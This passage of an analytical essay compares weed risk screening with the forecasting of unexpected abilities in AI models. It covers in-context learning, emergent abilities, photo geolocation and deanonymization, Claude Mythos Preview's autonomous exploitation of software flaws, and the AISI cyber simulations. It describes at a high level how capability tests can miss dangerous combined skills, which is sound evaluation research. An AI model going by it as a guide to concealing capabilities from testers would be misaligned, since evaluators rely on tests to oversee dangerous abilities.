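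*Weed risk assessment* (2012) is much more pessimistic. It concludes that such systems are usually not accurate enough when invasions are rare, even after allowing for the costs and benefits of each decision. That seems too sweeping, because the balance depends on how much damage an invader does, and some do a great deal. Its more serious criticism is that even improved systems might predict weeds no better than simply checking whether the plant has invaded other places and whether the climate suits it.

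### How much of the accuracy comes from the record?

The Australian score already includes a plant's record in other countries. Its published accuracy therefore depends partly on noticing that a plant has become a weed elsewhere and partly on predicting from its traits that it could become one. Researchers could separate the two by scoring the same plants again without the questions about their history.

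A plant's record of invading elsewhere clearly helps predict whether it will become invasive. In one comparison of plants introduced to the United States, 54 percent of the invasive species had also invaded elsewhere, versus 15 percent of the noninvasive species. If 2 percent of imports would become invasive and someone rejected plants on this record alone, about 7 percent of the rejections would be correct. The same calculation gives 19 percent for the full system. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of plants, but it suggests that the system's other questions improve its predictions. However, some of that improvement comes from questions about climate and weedy relatives, not the plant's own traits.

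The tests also had an advantage over a border official because they used plants whose fate in the region botanists already knew. Some of these plants may have built up their bad record elsewhere only after reaching the region. A fairer test would use only the information available when each plant first arrived.

A plant that nobody has moved before has no record of invasion to predict from. According to *The Worlds Worst Weeds Prediction and Prevention*, of more than 100 troublesome foreign weeds in the United States, only one in four had been a serious agricultural weed elsewhere, and many had no record as weeds at all. This share is lower than the 54 percent above partly because the standard is stricter, since a plant can invade a place without becoming a serious farm weed.

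Hulme (2024), in *Trouble on the horizon*, reports a similar gap for foreign species in general. Specialists who list likely invaders usually start from databases of known ones, but more than half of the foreign species recorded since 1950 had not previously established themselves outside their native region. The lists therefore leave out a large group of species among which new invaders could appear. Most of these newcomers may be harmless, so the figure does not mean that the lists miss half of the damage. Hulme also found that even exercises meant to look further ahead mostly named issues that researchers already knew well.

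Biologists can judge such species only by their traits and native habitats, and the evidence on these is mixed. In 1965 the botanist Herbert Baker described an "ideal weed" that grows fast, tolerates many conditions and can reproduce from a single plant. Later studies often found fast growth in invasive plants, but many other traits help in one place and not in another. For example, large seeds may do better on a dry site, but small seeds travel more easily. *Remember your roots (if you're an invasive plant, that is)* summarizes research by Pfadenhauer and colleagues (2023), who found that invasive plants were more likely to come from regions with widely varied habitats. According to the same summary, it is unclear which criteria in current screening systems work.

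A study of disease-carrying mosquitoes offers a cleaner test, but its result is not yet known. *Trait-based prediction of disease-vector mosquito invasion potential* trained models on the traits and native climates of mosquito species. The models identified 24 species that have no known history of invasion but resemble mosquitoes people have accidentally carried to new regions. Seventeen of them also looked capable of establishing themselves. If many of the 24 spread in the coming decades and few of the other species do, that will show biologists can predict which species will invade without relying on records of past invasions by those species.

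### Can anyone list new functions beforehand?

Weed screening predicts one familiar outcome, the spread of a plant. Predicting what new uses traits will acquire is harder. Stuart Kauffman, Giuseppe Longo and Maël Montévil argue that nobody can list all of these uses in advance. A physicist predicting a planet's path knows from the start which quantities to follow, but a biologist doesn't, because each part of an organism has countless effects, and which of them becomes useful depends on surroundings that other organisms keep changing. Their example is the swim bladder, which helps a fish stay at a given depth. Once fish had swim bladders, a worm or a bacterium could evolve to live in one.

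Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, takes nearly the opposite view and calls evolution "remarkably predictable". His evidence is convergence, in which separate lineages evolve similar solutions. Flight evolved at least twice, and possibly four times, among the two-legged dinosaurs that include the ancestors of birds. Poisonous frogs in Madagascar closely resemble the unrelated poison-arrow frogs of the American tropics. Some bacteria enclose enzymes in many-sided protein shells that look strikingly like virus coats but evolved independently of them. Conway Morris infers that only a few solutions work well and that evolution tends to find them.

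He applies the same reasoning to Lenski's bacteria. He accepts that the path to citrate use in that one population depended on chance. But most other microbes can use citrate, and wild *E. coli* can do so with genes carried on small, separate pieces of DNA. He therefore considers the role of chance real but "of only parochial relevance". This is a fair point about whether citrate use will evolve somewhere, but it doesn't help predict which of twelve flasks will produce it, or whether that will take 300 generations or 30,000.

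Convergence is also weaker evidence than the number of examples suggests. Conway Morris collected cases in which evolution repeated itself but made no comparable count of traits that arose only once, so his list can't show how often evolution repeats itself. Lists of exaptations have the same limitation. Jablonski adds that lineages may converge because they can vary in only a few ways, not because one solution is best. In a famous case of convergence, anole lizards on different Caribbean islands evolved similar body sizes and legs to suit similar habitats. Their skulls have converged too, but in a different pattern from their legs, and many mainland anoles don't fit the island types at all.

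Kauffman, Longo and Montévil argue convincingly that no list of functions will ever be complete, but they don't estimate how often the missing functions matter. An incomplete list might still contain nearly everything important. Barve and Wagner's successful forecast for metabolic networks doesn't refute this argument, because they fixed the list of foods before they began.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Once biologists have seen a trait evolve several times, convergence justifies expecting it to evolve again, much as they would expect trouble from a plant that has already invaded three countries. Kauffman, Longo and Montévil are mainly concerned with the first appearance of a function, when there is no earlier case to learn from. Someone who had seen one feathered dinosaur take to the air could reasonably have expected others to do the same, but before that the only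 evidence would have been warm, feathered animals that did not yet fly.

Weed screening also succeeds without a list of functions. Suppose assessors reject a plant because it grows fast and its relatives are weeds. Their prediction is right even if the plant would have spread because of a defensive chemical that nobody had studied. They only need to know what harm to look for. Similarly, a mock firm with a payment system could reveal a method of fraud that its designers had not imagined. But weed assessors can link traits to that harm only because hundreds of plants have already caused it.

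## Which abilities have AI models shown that nobody trained or tested them for?

AI developers have some past cases to learn from, though far fewer than weed assessors do. The same questions help with each: whether the developer trained the model for the ability, whether anyone already had a test for it, who found it and how long after training, and which of the four ways to miss an ability applies. The first question is the hardest to answer. Language models train on examples of almost everything people do in writing, so it is more useful to ask whether the developer set out to teach the ability. Companies publish little about their training, and for recent models outsiders often have only the company's word.

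### Learning from examples in the prompt

OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, only to predict the next piece of text in a document. Yet when a user put a few worked examples of a task in the prompt, the model could often solve a new case. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model's parameters, the numbers set during training, do not change, so nothing carries over to the next prompt.

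In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) measured how examples in the prompt affected GPT-3's performance on arithmetic and other tasks. GPT-3 got 34 percent of three-digit additions right without examples and about 80 percent with them. The researchers searched the training text for 2,000 of these additions and found only 17, so the model had not simply memorized the answers. A version with 13 billion parameters instead of 175 billion got fewer than 10 percent right even with examples.

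OpenAI was looking for in-context learning, although people sometimes describe it as an accidental discovery. A year before GPT-3, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, showed its predecessor a few pairs of English and French sentences and asked it to translate another sentence. They had tried to keep pages in other languages out of its training text, so it had seen very little French. It scored a poor 11.5 on a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. Brown and colleagues expected a larger model to do better and tested GPT-3 on more than two dozen existing sets of tasks. GPT-3 scored 39.2 on the same translation test.

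GPT-3's ability to write simple computer programs was more of a surprise. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) report in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that OpenAI noticed this ability in early work with the model, which it had not explicitly trained to write code. They then wrote a test of 164 programming problems, and GPT-3 solved none of them. A smaller model that OpenAI had trained further on public code solved 28.8 percent with a single attempt at each problem and about 70 percent with 100 attempts at each. Programming began as a weak by-product and became strong only after OpenAI trained for it, much as selection improved feathers for flight. GPT-3's score of zero is a warning for evaluators because the test did not detect an ability that people had already seen in casual use.

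Outsiders also brought out abilities that developers had missed. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) raised a later OpenAI model's score on a set of arithmetic word problems from 17.7 to 78.7 percent by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompts. The ability was under-elicited, because arithmetic tests already existed and only the wording of the prompt had changed.

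### Do abilities appear suddenly?

If new abilities appear without warning as models grow, tests on today's model reveal little about the next one. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. The paper collects dozens of examples, including a task in which a model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, and researchers could reasonably have concluded that this kind of model could not do the task. PaLM, a much larger Google model of the same general kind, then did better than chance.

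Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, answered that the suddenness usually comes from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten symbols, the model gets each one right with probability *p*, and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. The score is then *p*¹⁰. If *p* rises steadily with the size of the model, the score stays near zero for a long time and then shoots up:

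| Chance of getting each symbol right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 98% | 82% |

Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family by how many symbols were wrong, and the apparent jump in ability became a gradual improvement. In a large public collection of tasks, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. Small tests also make gains look sudden because they often miss low success rates. A model that is right once in a thousand attempts has a 90 percent chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. Schaeffer and colleagues also made image-processing networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

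Their explanation covers many of the published examples, and Wei and colleagues had themselves mentioned scoring as a possible cause. A gradual score gives earlier warning, but an all-or-nothing score is often the right one for judging danger. A false invoice with one wrong digit in the account number earns the criminal nothing, so the fraud becomes possible quite suddenly, even if the skill behind it grew slowly.

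Later work showed that scoring is only part of the explanation. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their loss, which measures how badly they predict text. Models with the same loss did about equally well on other tasks, whatever their size. On some tasks, however, every model scored no better than chance until its loss fell below a certain point, even under gradual scoring. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found that multiple-choice scores are also hard to forecast because they depend on the probability a model assigns to each wrong answer offered, which is harder to predict than the probability it assigns to the right one.

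Researchers can forecast new abilities to some extent. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained small models directly on a task and found that the ability then appeared at a lower level of general skill. They could sometimes use this to predict whether the ability would appear in ordinary models that used up to four times as much computation. This gives useful but short notice, since a fourfold increase takes under eight months at the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's illustration of normal progress.

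Some jumps are artifacts of scoring, others remain under gradual scoring, and researchers can predict some of them. But all of these methods start with a task that someone has already written down, so they would not help evaluators who had not thought to test for an ability such as forging letterheads.

### Photographs and anonymous authors

Some abilities outside the usual lists affect privacy. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model it had trained to match 400 million images with their captions. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports that the developers noticed while working on CLIP that it could recognize many places. They had no test for this ability, so they found it early only by chance. They then built a test from photographs taken in 211 countries and territories. With the help of a million reference photographs,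 CLIP located pictures about as well as several systems that other researchers had designed for the purpose, though not as well as the best.

OpenAI's 2023 safety report on the version of GPT-4 that could read images included tests of whether the model could name the city in a photograph. Two years later, general-purpose models were good enough at this to worry people who post pictures online. In *VLMs as GeoGuessr Masters*, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested four models on 1,200 images, and the best named the right city for 53.8 percent. Accuracy was lower in poorer and less populated regions. In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo and colleagues (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 came within a mile of the true location in 60 percent of cases. Unlike earlier models, o3 could enlarge parts of a picture and search the web while it worked. Some of its skill depended on these tools, so a tester who gave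 it only the image would have underestimated it.

Models can also work out who wrote something. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave language models Reddit comments and asked for facts about the people who wrote them, such as where they lived and what they earned. The best model's first guess was right up to 85 percent of the time. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) used language models to identify people. They took accounts that belonged to the same person, removed the obvious links, and had language models pick out revealing details, search for candidates and compare the most likely ones. At best, the system found 68 percent of the true matches, and nine in ten of the matches it proposed were right. The best method without a language model found almost none at that level of accuracy.

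The 68 percent figure probably overstates the danger to someone who is careful. Lermen and colleagues needed to know the right answers, so for one of their tests they used people who had publicly linked their own accounts, and such people may also reveal more in what they write. But the result is a good example of a combined ability. Reading, searching and comparing are ordinary skills that every developer tries to improve, and a high score on any one of them doesn't look dangerous. None of the company frameworks described earlier has a threshold for identifying anonymous people. That may be reasonable, since the frameworks are about catastrophes, but a government looking for dissidents could do serious harm with this ability.

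### Claude Mythos Preview

The unexpected hacking skill of Claude Mythos Preview led Anthropic to withhold the model from general release. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable, so for the first time the company spent 24 hours reviewing a model's behavior before allowing wide internal use. Staff began using an early version on February 24, 2026. In tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploited them by itself. On April 7, Anthropic announced that it would limit access to a small number of partners, mainly organizations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity.

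Anthropic attributes these skills to "general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy" and says it did not explicitly train for them. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* goes further, reporting that the company did not train the model on security-related tasks at all. These claims differ because a developer could include some security exercises among thousands of programming tasks without intending to produce an expert hacker.

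The AI researcher Beren Millidge suspects that Anthropic trained Mythos Preview directly on cyberattacks. Millidge has no inside information and calls the idea highly speculative, but gives several reasons for it. A sharp rise in one skill usually follows targeted training, while making a model larger tends to improve everything modestly. Mythos Preview improved most in cybersecurity, a good deal in programming, and less elsewhere. Hacking also suits reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever succeeded. A model can practice on plenty of public software, and a computer can easily check whether an attack worked. Anthropic had already built hacking exercises for its safety tests and could have turned them into training material.

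The pattern of scores fits both explanations, because better programming should help most in the fields closest to programming. Someone who can find and repair a flaw has already done much of the work of exploiting it. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public results by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, reports that an early version of the model was about as good at cybersecurity as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much better. A large part of the gain therefore seems to have come late in training, when developers do most of their reinforcement learning. This gives some support to Millidge's emphasis on that stage, but it doesn't show whether the training tasks were about security. Anthropic's account deserves more weight than Millidge's because the company knows what it trained the model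 on, though its wording does not rule out some security training.

This dispute affects how much we can learn about by-products from this case. If Anthropic is right, training for programming also produced the ability to hack, just as selection for living on glucose usually also produced the ability to live on fructose. If Millidge is right, the case is more like that of the bacteria that Van Hofwegen and colleagues selected for growth on citrate. Millidge also expected that other developers could copy the result within about a year, even with models whose parameters anyone can download.

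To measure the jump, Epoch AI separates finding flaws from exploiting them, since an attacker needs to do both. For exploitation, it combined about fifteen sets of tests into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, but the April version clearly did better on the harder tests.

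The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. The number of publicly recorded serious flaws among 21 large organizations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, and a rise in spending could explain much of the increase. The security startup AISLE claimed that even some small, freely available models could recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. The maintainers of curl, heavily checked software for transferring data, found one minor flaw and four false alarms in the results of a Mythos Preview scan. They had already used other AI tools, which had apparently found most of the flaws.

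Older models may therefore have been better at finding flaws than anyone realized, because nobody had spent as much money on having them look. If so, the skill was under-elicited in those models. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage comes more from raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws are serious than from finding flaws. These abilities matter in practice because human experts have limited time to check reports.

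The evaluators' list of subjects worked for Mythos Preview itself because it already included cybersecurity, which they had been watching for years. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute had tracked it since 2023, and when its tests became too easy, it replaced them with harder ones, up to simulated attacks with many steps. Anthropic also ran its own cybersecurity tests and gave the model to outside groups, including government organizations. Because the danger was of a familiar kind, testers only needed to notice how far it had grown, and they did so before the public had access to the model.

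The thresholds in Anthropic's policy played a smaller part in the decision to restrict the model. Anthropic says in a footnote that they did not require it to hold the model back. Staff chose to do so after seeing the test results. A company that restricted models only when they crossed a written threshold could have seen the same results and released the model.

Even when a test covers an ability, it may be too easy to show differences between models. According to Epoch AI, scores were close to the maximum on many of the tests first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5, which hid the difference between the models. Newer tests such as ExploitBench revealed it, but no public test for finding flaws in source code was hard enough. ExploitBench soon became too easy as well. OpenAI reports that its later GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on it, compared with 78.5 percent for the company's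 previous best cybersecurity model, and that Astra meets the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's framework.

Part of the case does resemble a combined ability. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's greatest concern in its testing was the model's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then assemble them into a complete one. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which used the model, also noted that it could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. A security team that rates each flaw separately would have ranked all of them near the bottom of its list.

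### Designing proteins

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described another example. Biologists usually design new proteins with specialized models, but the general-purpose GPT-6 models did it by reasoning and writing code. Laboratory tests found evidence that the designed proteins could bind, or attach, to five target molecules. Many medicines work by binding in this way. About 11 percent of the designs bound, according to UA.News's summary of a report in *Nature*.

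A biologist can order many designs at once. At an 11 percent success rate, 20 designs would give a 90 percent chance of at least one that binds, if the results were independent. But some targets are much harder than others, so the chance would be lower for a difficult one. OpenAI also used specialized models to supply some of the sequences and help choose candidates, so the result is partly due to those tools, despite the word "intrinsic" in the title.

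It is unclear whether OpenAI trained for this, because a model described as "general-purpose" may still have had a lot of biology in its training. But evaluators were already looking at closely related skills. In June, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* had found an earlier OpenAI model excellent at carrying out protein-design workflows. The October tests in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) included predicting how proteins function. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes another OpenAI test of whether a model can invent new methods in computational biology. OpenAI ran that test because scientific creativity might open dangerous lines of research that are "hard to anticipate".

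Protein design was therefore close to the list, if not on it. The ordinary tests did not include laboratory work. A written exam can show that a model knows how proteins bind, but someone has to make a newly designed protein to learn whether it binds, so this is mainly a setting-dependent ability.

### A disputed discovery

In September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a finding that would be a more striking case if the company's account holds up. Biologists first noticed CRISPR, a bacterial defense system that scientists later turned into a gene-editing tool, as an odd pattern of repeats in the DNA of certain bacteria. Anthropic set about 950 Claude agents to search DNA databases for 21 hours, with what it calls only high-level direction from its scientists. Constantin's *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job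 is still unknown* (2026) reports that one agent spotted the repeats by eye, which led the company to a new enzyme system. Nobody yet knows what the system does.

A rival team disputes how independent the discovery was. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports objections from Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen. Mestre called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately copying the work, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic told *The New York Times* that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

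If Anthropic is right, both teams found the same thing independently, as often happens in science, and the agents deserve credit for noticing it. If Anthropic's scientists steered the search toward this kind of pattern, the case shows only that Claude can carry out a search that experts designed. If the finding leaked from the Copenhagen conversations, Claude had access to the answer beforehand, but there is no public evidence of a leak. Records of what the scientists told the agents would help show which explanation is right.

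The particular enzyme system was a surprise, but even on Anthropic's account, the discovery was not wholly unexpected, because the company had been trying to make discoveries of that kind. It had formed the research group in the spring to see whether general AI models could speed up such discoveries, and it gave the agents databases and plenty of time. The same team also works on training Claude in biology.

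### A biased sample

These cases cannot show how often models gain unexpected abilities, any more than famous exaptations show how often traits gain new uses. People remember the surprises that impressed them, and nobody keeps a full record of the abilities that people looked for in new models and did not find. Companies also have commercial reasons to announce a scientific discovery, while a criminal who finds a new use for a model has good reason to hide it.

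The delays are misleading too. Most of these abilities came to light within weeks or months, but even GPT-3 is only six years old, so an ability that takes ten years to notice could not yet be among them. These are also only the cases where somebody eventually looked, usually because they already had an idea of what they might find. Only the discoveries of GPT-3's programming ability and CLIP's recognition of places clearly began with someone noticing an ability they had no test for.

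| Ability | Did the developer train for it? | Was it on a test list? | Who found it? | How long after training? | Way to miss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from examples (GPT-3) | No | Yes, OpenAI tested for it on purpose | OpenAI | Before publication | Under-elicited if the prompt has no examples |
| Writing programs (GPT-3) | Not explicitly | No | OpenAI | In early work with the model | Unlisted |
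| Locating photographs (CLIP, later o3) | No for CLIP, unclear for o3 | Not at first, but by 2023 | OpenAI for CLIP | During development | Unlisted, later setting-dependent |
| Identifying anonymous people | No sign of it | Not in the main company frameworks | Independent studies | After release | Combined |
| Exploiting software flaws (Mythos Preview) | Disputed | Yes | Anthropic and outside testers | Within six weeks of first internal use | Tests caught it, but separate tests could miss the combination |
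| Designing proteins (GPT-6) | Unclear | Related skills were | OpenAI | Reported in the month of GPT-6.2's release | Setting-dependent |
| Finding a CRISPR-like system (Claude) | Partly, through training in biology | No known test | Anthropic, though its independence is disputed | Not public | Setting-dependent, if the agents found it themselves |

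## Can tests of separate skills predict what a model does when it combines them?

The system that identified anonymous people combined reading, searching and comparing. A tester with a list of just those three skills could easily have tried them together, but nobody can try every combination from a long list. Fifty skills give 1,225 pairs, 19,600 sets of three and about 10 billion sets of ten. Each set would also need more than one test, because people can use the same skills in a different order or for a different purpose.

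Testers could try a random sample of the combinations instead. But even if they found nothing dangerous in 300 random sets of four skills, about 1 percent of all the sets, or 2,300, could still be dangerous by the 3/*n* rule for repeated failures. A random sample shows how well a model combines skills on average, but a criminal needs only one combination that works. Being able to calculate the combined result from the separate scores would help testers a great deal.

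### Twenty steps in a row

The simplest prediction comes from multiplying the probabilities of success at each step. If a task has *n* steps and a model succeeds at each independently with probability *p*, it completes the task with probability *p*ⁿ. This is also the "no interaction" baseline on a logarithmic scale. The table gives the results for twenty steps, including when the model can repeat a failed step.

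| Success rate per step | One try per step | Up to two tries | Up to three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 44% | 85% |
| 90% | 12% | 82% | 98% |
| 95% | 36% | 95% | 99.8% |

Raising the success rate per step from 80 to 95 percent makes the model about thirty times as likely to finish the whole task. In ten attempts, a tester would probably see no successes from the weaker model and three or four from the stronger one. That could easily look like a new ability, although the weaker model can do everything the stronger one can, only less reliably.

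Retries make an even bigger difference, but they work only if the model detects that a step has failed and the failure doesn't end the task. For example, a model can rerun a program that crashes, but it can't undo the suspicion that a false invoice has raised in the accounts department.

As in the invoice fraud, the formula also assumes that the steps are independent. If they aren't, a model with an 80 percent success rate per step could complete the whole task up to 80 percent of the time, or less than 1 percent if early mistakes go unnoticed and spoil every later step. Multiplying separate scores also assumes that the model is as good at a step in the middle of a long task as it is when tested on that step alone.

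### A theory of combined skills

Language models seem to combine skills in ways that never appeared in their training text. With 10,000 basic skills, there would be over 400 trillion sets of four, far too many for any collection of text to cover. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) tries to explain how a model could learn combinations that its training text doesn't include.

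They assume that understanding any piece of text requires a random set of basic skills. Their example is a sentence about a city council that refuses protesters a permit "because they feared violence". To work out who "they" are, a reader needs grammar, a grasp of cause and effect, and some knowledge of councils and protests. They define a model's competence at a skill as its success rate on simple multiple-choice questions about texts that require that skill, and its competence at a pair of skills as its success rate on questions about texts that require both.

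The theory relies on scaling laws rather than a description of what happens inside a model during training. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to experiments, that relate a model's prediction errors to its size and the amount of text it learned from. Under one well-known law, making both ten times larger roughly halves the avoidable error, which is the part not caused by the unpredictability of language. Arora and Goyal also assume that wrong answers to the questions fall in proportion to this avoidable error.

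Suppose a model misunderstands 10 percent of texts, and a version ten times larger misunderstands 5 percent. If the texts are joined at random in pairs, the larger model will misunderstand some part of about 10 percent of the joined texts, which matches the smaller model's rate on single texts. Each joined text requires twice as many skills, so it can be treated as a text that requires pairs of skills. Any mathematical guarantee about the smaller model's single skills therefore also applies to the larger model's pairs of skills. After another tenfold increase in size, the same guarantee covers sets of four. Arora and Goyal call these lower bounds, so combined skills could improve faster.

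This theory helps explain how combined abilities could follow soon after separate ones without anyone training for them, but it is much less useful for predicting a particular combination. Its guarantees take the form "at least 80 percent of skills have an error rate of at most 16 percent", so the error rate on the other 20 percent could be anything. The theory also assumes that skills are mixed at random within a body of text. Arora and Goyal allow for separate bodies of specialized text, such as finance or science, but they can't say how fast a model improves within each one. An evaluator worried about invoice fraud would still have to test for it.

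### Random skills and a rare topic

The theory led to a test called *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023). The test draws *k* skills and one topic at random and asks the model to illustrate all the skills in at most *k* − 1 sentences about the topic. It draws from 101 language skills that Wikipedia covers, such as metaphor and the red herring, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and dueling. The team published only a tenth of each list so that developers could not train for the rest.

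An answer that must combine *k* skills can earn *k* + 3 points, one for each skill and one each for staying on the topic, making sense and keeping to the length limit. Each model wrote three texts for each of 100 combinations, and only the best of the three counted. GPT-4 graded each text three times. The task is hard for people too, as the researchers needed more than seven minutes on average to answer a question with four skills.

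The table shows how often three models of the time earned full marks. For the harder version, Yu and colleagues removed the 17 most common skills and gave no credit for any skill the text mentioned by name.

| Skills to combine | GPT-4 | GPT-4, harder version | GPT-3.5 Turbo | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 95% | 53% | 28% |
| 3 | 68% | 66% | 20% | 2% |
| 4 | 52% | 48% | 8% | 0% |
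| 5 | 36% | 12% | 4% | – |
| 6 | 29% | 8% | – | – |

GPT-4 could have copied some of these answers from its training text, but probably not all of them. Yu and colleagues estimated that one of the less common skills appears in at most 1.44 percent of sentences on average and a topic in at most 0.22 percent, and that the training text has at most 50 billion sentences. The expected number of sentences that match a given set of five skills and a topic is then at most

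0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50,000,000,000 ≈ 0.07.

So at most about 7 percent of the combinations could have appeared in the text, but GPT-4 earned full marks on 12 percent. At least a third of its successes must therefore have been on new combinations. With six skills, at most 0.1 percent could have appeared and GPT-4 earned full marks on 8 percent, so nearly all of its successes must have been on new combinations.

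The estimate is based on a public collection of text because OpenAI has not released GPT-4's training data. It also assumes that skills occur independently of one another, which the team checked only for pairs. These problems could affect the conclusion for five skills, where the margin is small, but the conclusion is fairly safe for six, where the margin is about eightyfold.

The results can also be used to check whether multiplying works. When the test asked for two skills, GPT-4 illustrated 96 percent of the skills requested. At that rate, it would have illustrated all six skills in 0.96⁶, or 78 percent, of cases when asked for six, but it did so in 29 percent. This is mostly because its rate for each skill fell to 84 percent with six skills, and 0.84⁶ is 35 percent, which is close to the real result. The comparison is rough, since the published figures count the best of three texts. But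 it suggests that multiplying works reasonably well with the rate for each skill in sets of six, which has to be measured by testing sets of six.

Ordinary tests did not predict the scores well either. Qwen-14B-Chat beat LLaMA-2-70B on tests of knowledge, programming and arithmetic, but earned full marks on 16 percent of the pairs, against 28 percent for LLaMA-2-70B. Yu and colleagues suspect that some developers had trained their models for the popular tests. Skill at arithmetic may also be a poor predictor of skill at rhetoric.

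Grading is another weakness. When LLaMA-2 did the grading, it favored models from its own family. When five researchers did it, their grades differed more from one another than their average differed from GPT-4's grade.

### Small blue triangles

Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what GPT-4 was trained on, so Yu and colleagues had to estimate it. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, avoided this problem by training a small image generator from scratch. Each picture showed a circle or triangle that was red or blue and large or small. The training pictures included only four of the eight combinations. Three of the missing combinations differed from some training picture in a single feature. The fourth, a small blue triangle, differed from every training picture in at least two.

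The generator learned the missing combinations in order of distance, the nearer ones after about 20 passes through the training pictures and the small blue triangle after about 40. The researchers used automatic classifiers to estimate the separate chances that a picture had the right shape, color and size, then multiplied the three. For small blue triangles, this product rose suddenly, but the average of the three chances rose smoothly because shape and size were right long before color was. A skill also seems to appear suddenly when a test gives credit for a ten-symbol answer only if every symbol is right.

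Okawa and colleagues describe the general pattern with a simple formula. Suppose that at each step of training a model has probability *p* of acquiring each of *n* separate abilities, independently of the others, and never loses one. After *t* steps it has all of them with probability

(1 − (1 − *p*)ᵗ)ⁿ.

With six abilities and a *p* of 5 percent, the chance that the model has any particular ability rises from 64 percent at step 20 to 95 percent at step 60. The chance that it has all six rises from 7 to 75 percent over the same period. Combinations therefore tend to appear later than the separate abilities, but their probability then rises quickly.

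The experiment also shows why separate scores can mislead. After 20 passes, the generator could use blue in combinations it had never seen, so a tester who tried those would have given it a good score for color, even though it still could not make a small triangle blue. In GPT-4's results too, the reliability of a skill depended on what the model had to combine it with.

A model may also have each separate skill but never learn to combine them. After training on a different set of four pictures that still included both shapes, both colors and both sizes, the generator drew small triangles instead of small circles. Further training did not fix this.

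Okawa and colleagues warn against applying their findings directly to large models, and the pattern held only partly when they used photographs of faces. Their experiment and Skill-Mix both date from 2023 and used models far weaker than current ones. For current models, the best comparisons between separate skills and whole tasks come from computer security.

### Short challenges and whole attacks

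The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on challenges, which each cover a specific skill, and on simulations. Each simulation is a network in which experts have arranged a chain of weaknesses, and the model must get from one end to the other. One simulation, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model solved 73 percent of the expert-level challenges and was the first to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, already completed an average of 16 steps, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview, so anyone counting steps could have predicted the success.

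If all 32 steps were equally hard, completing three attempts in ten would imply a success rate of 96 percent per step, and the failed attempts would have ended after 12 steps on average. They lasted about 18, which suggests that the hardest steps came late, although seven failures are too few to be sure. If they did, an average score for the separate skills would poorly predict performance on the whole task, because the result would depend on one or two hard steps.

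AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest single tasks every time. A newer version of the model completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did nearly as well on the long single tasks and completed The Last Ones three times in ten. An evaluator who looked only at the single tasks would have expected both models to finish the simulations more often than they did.

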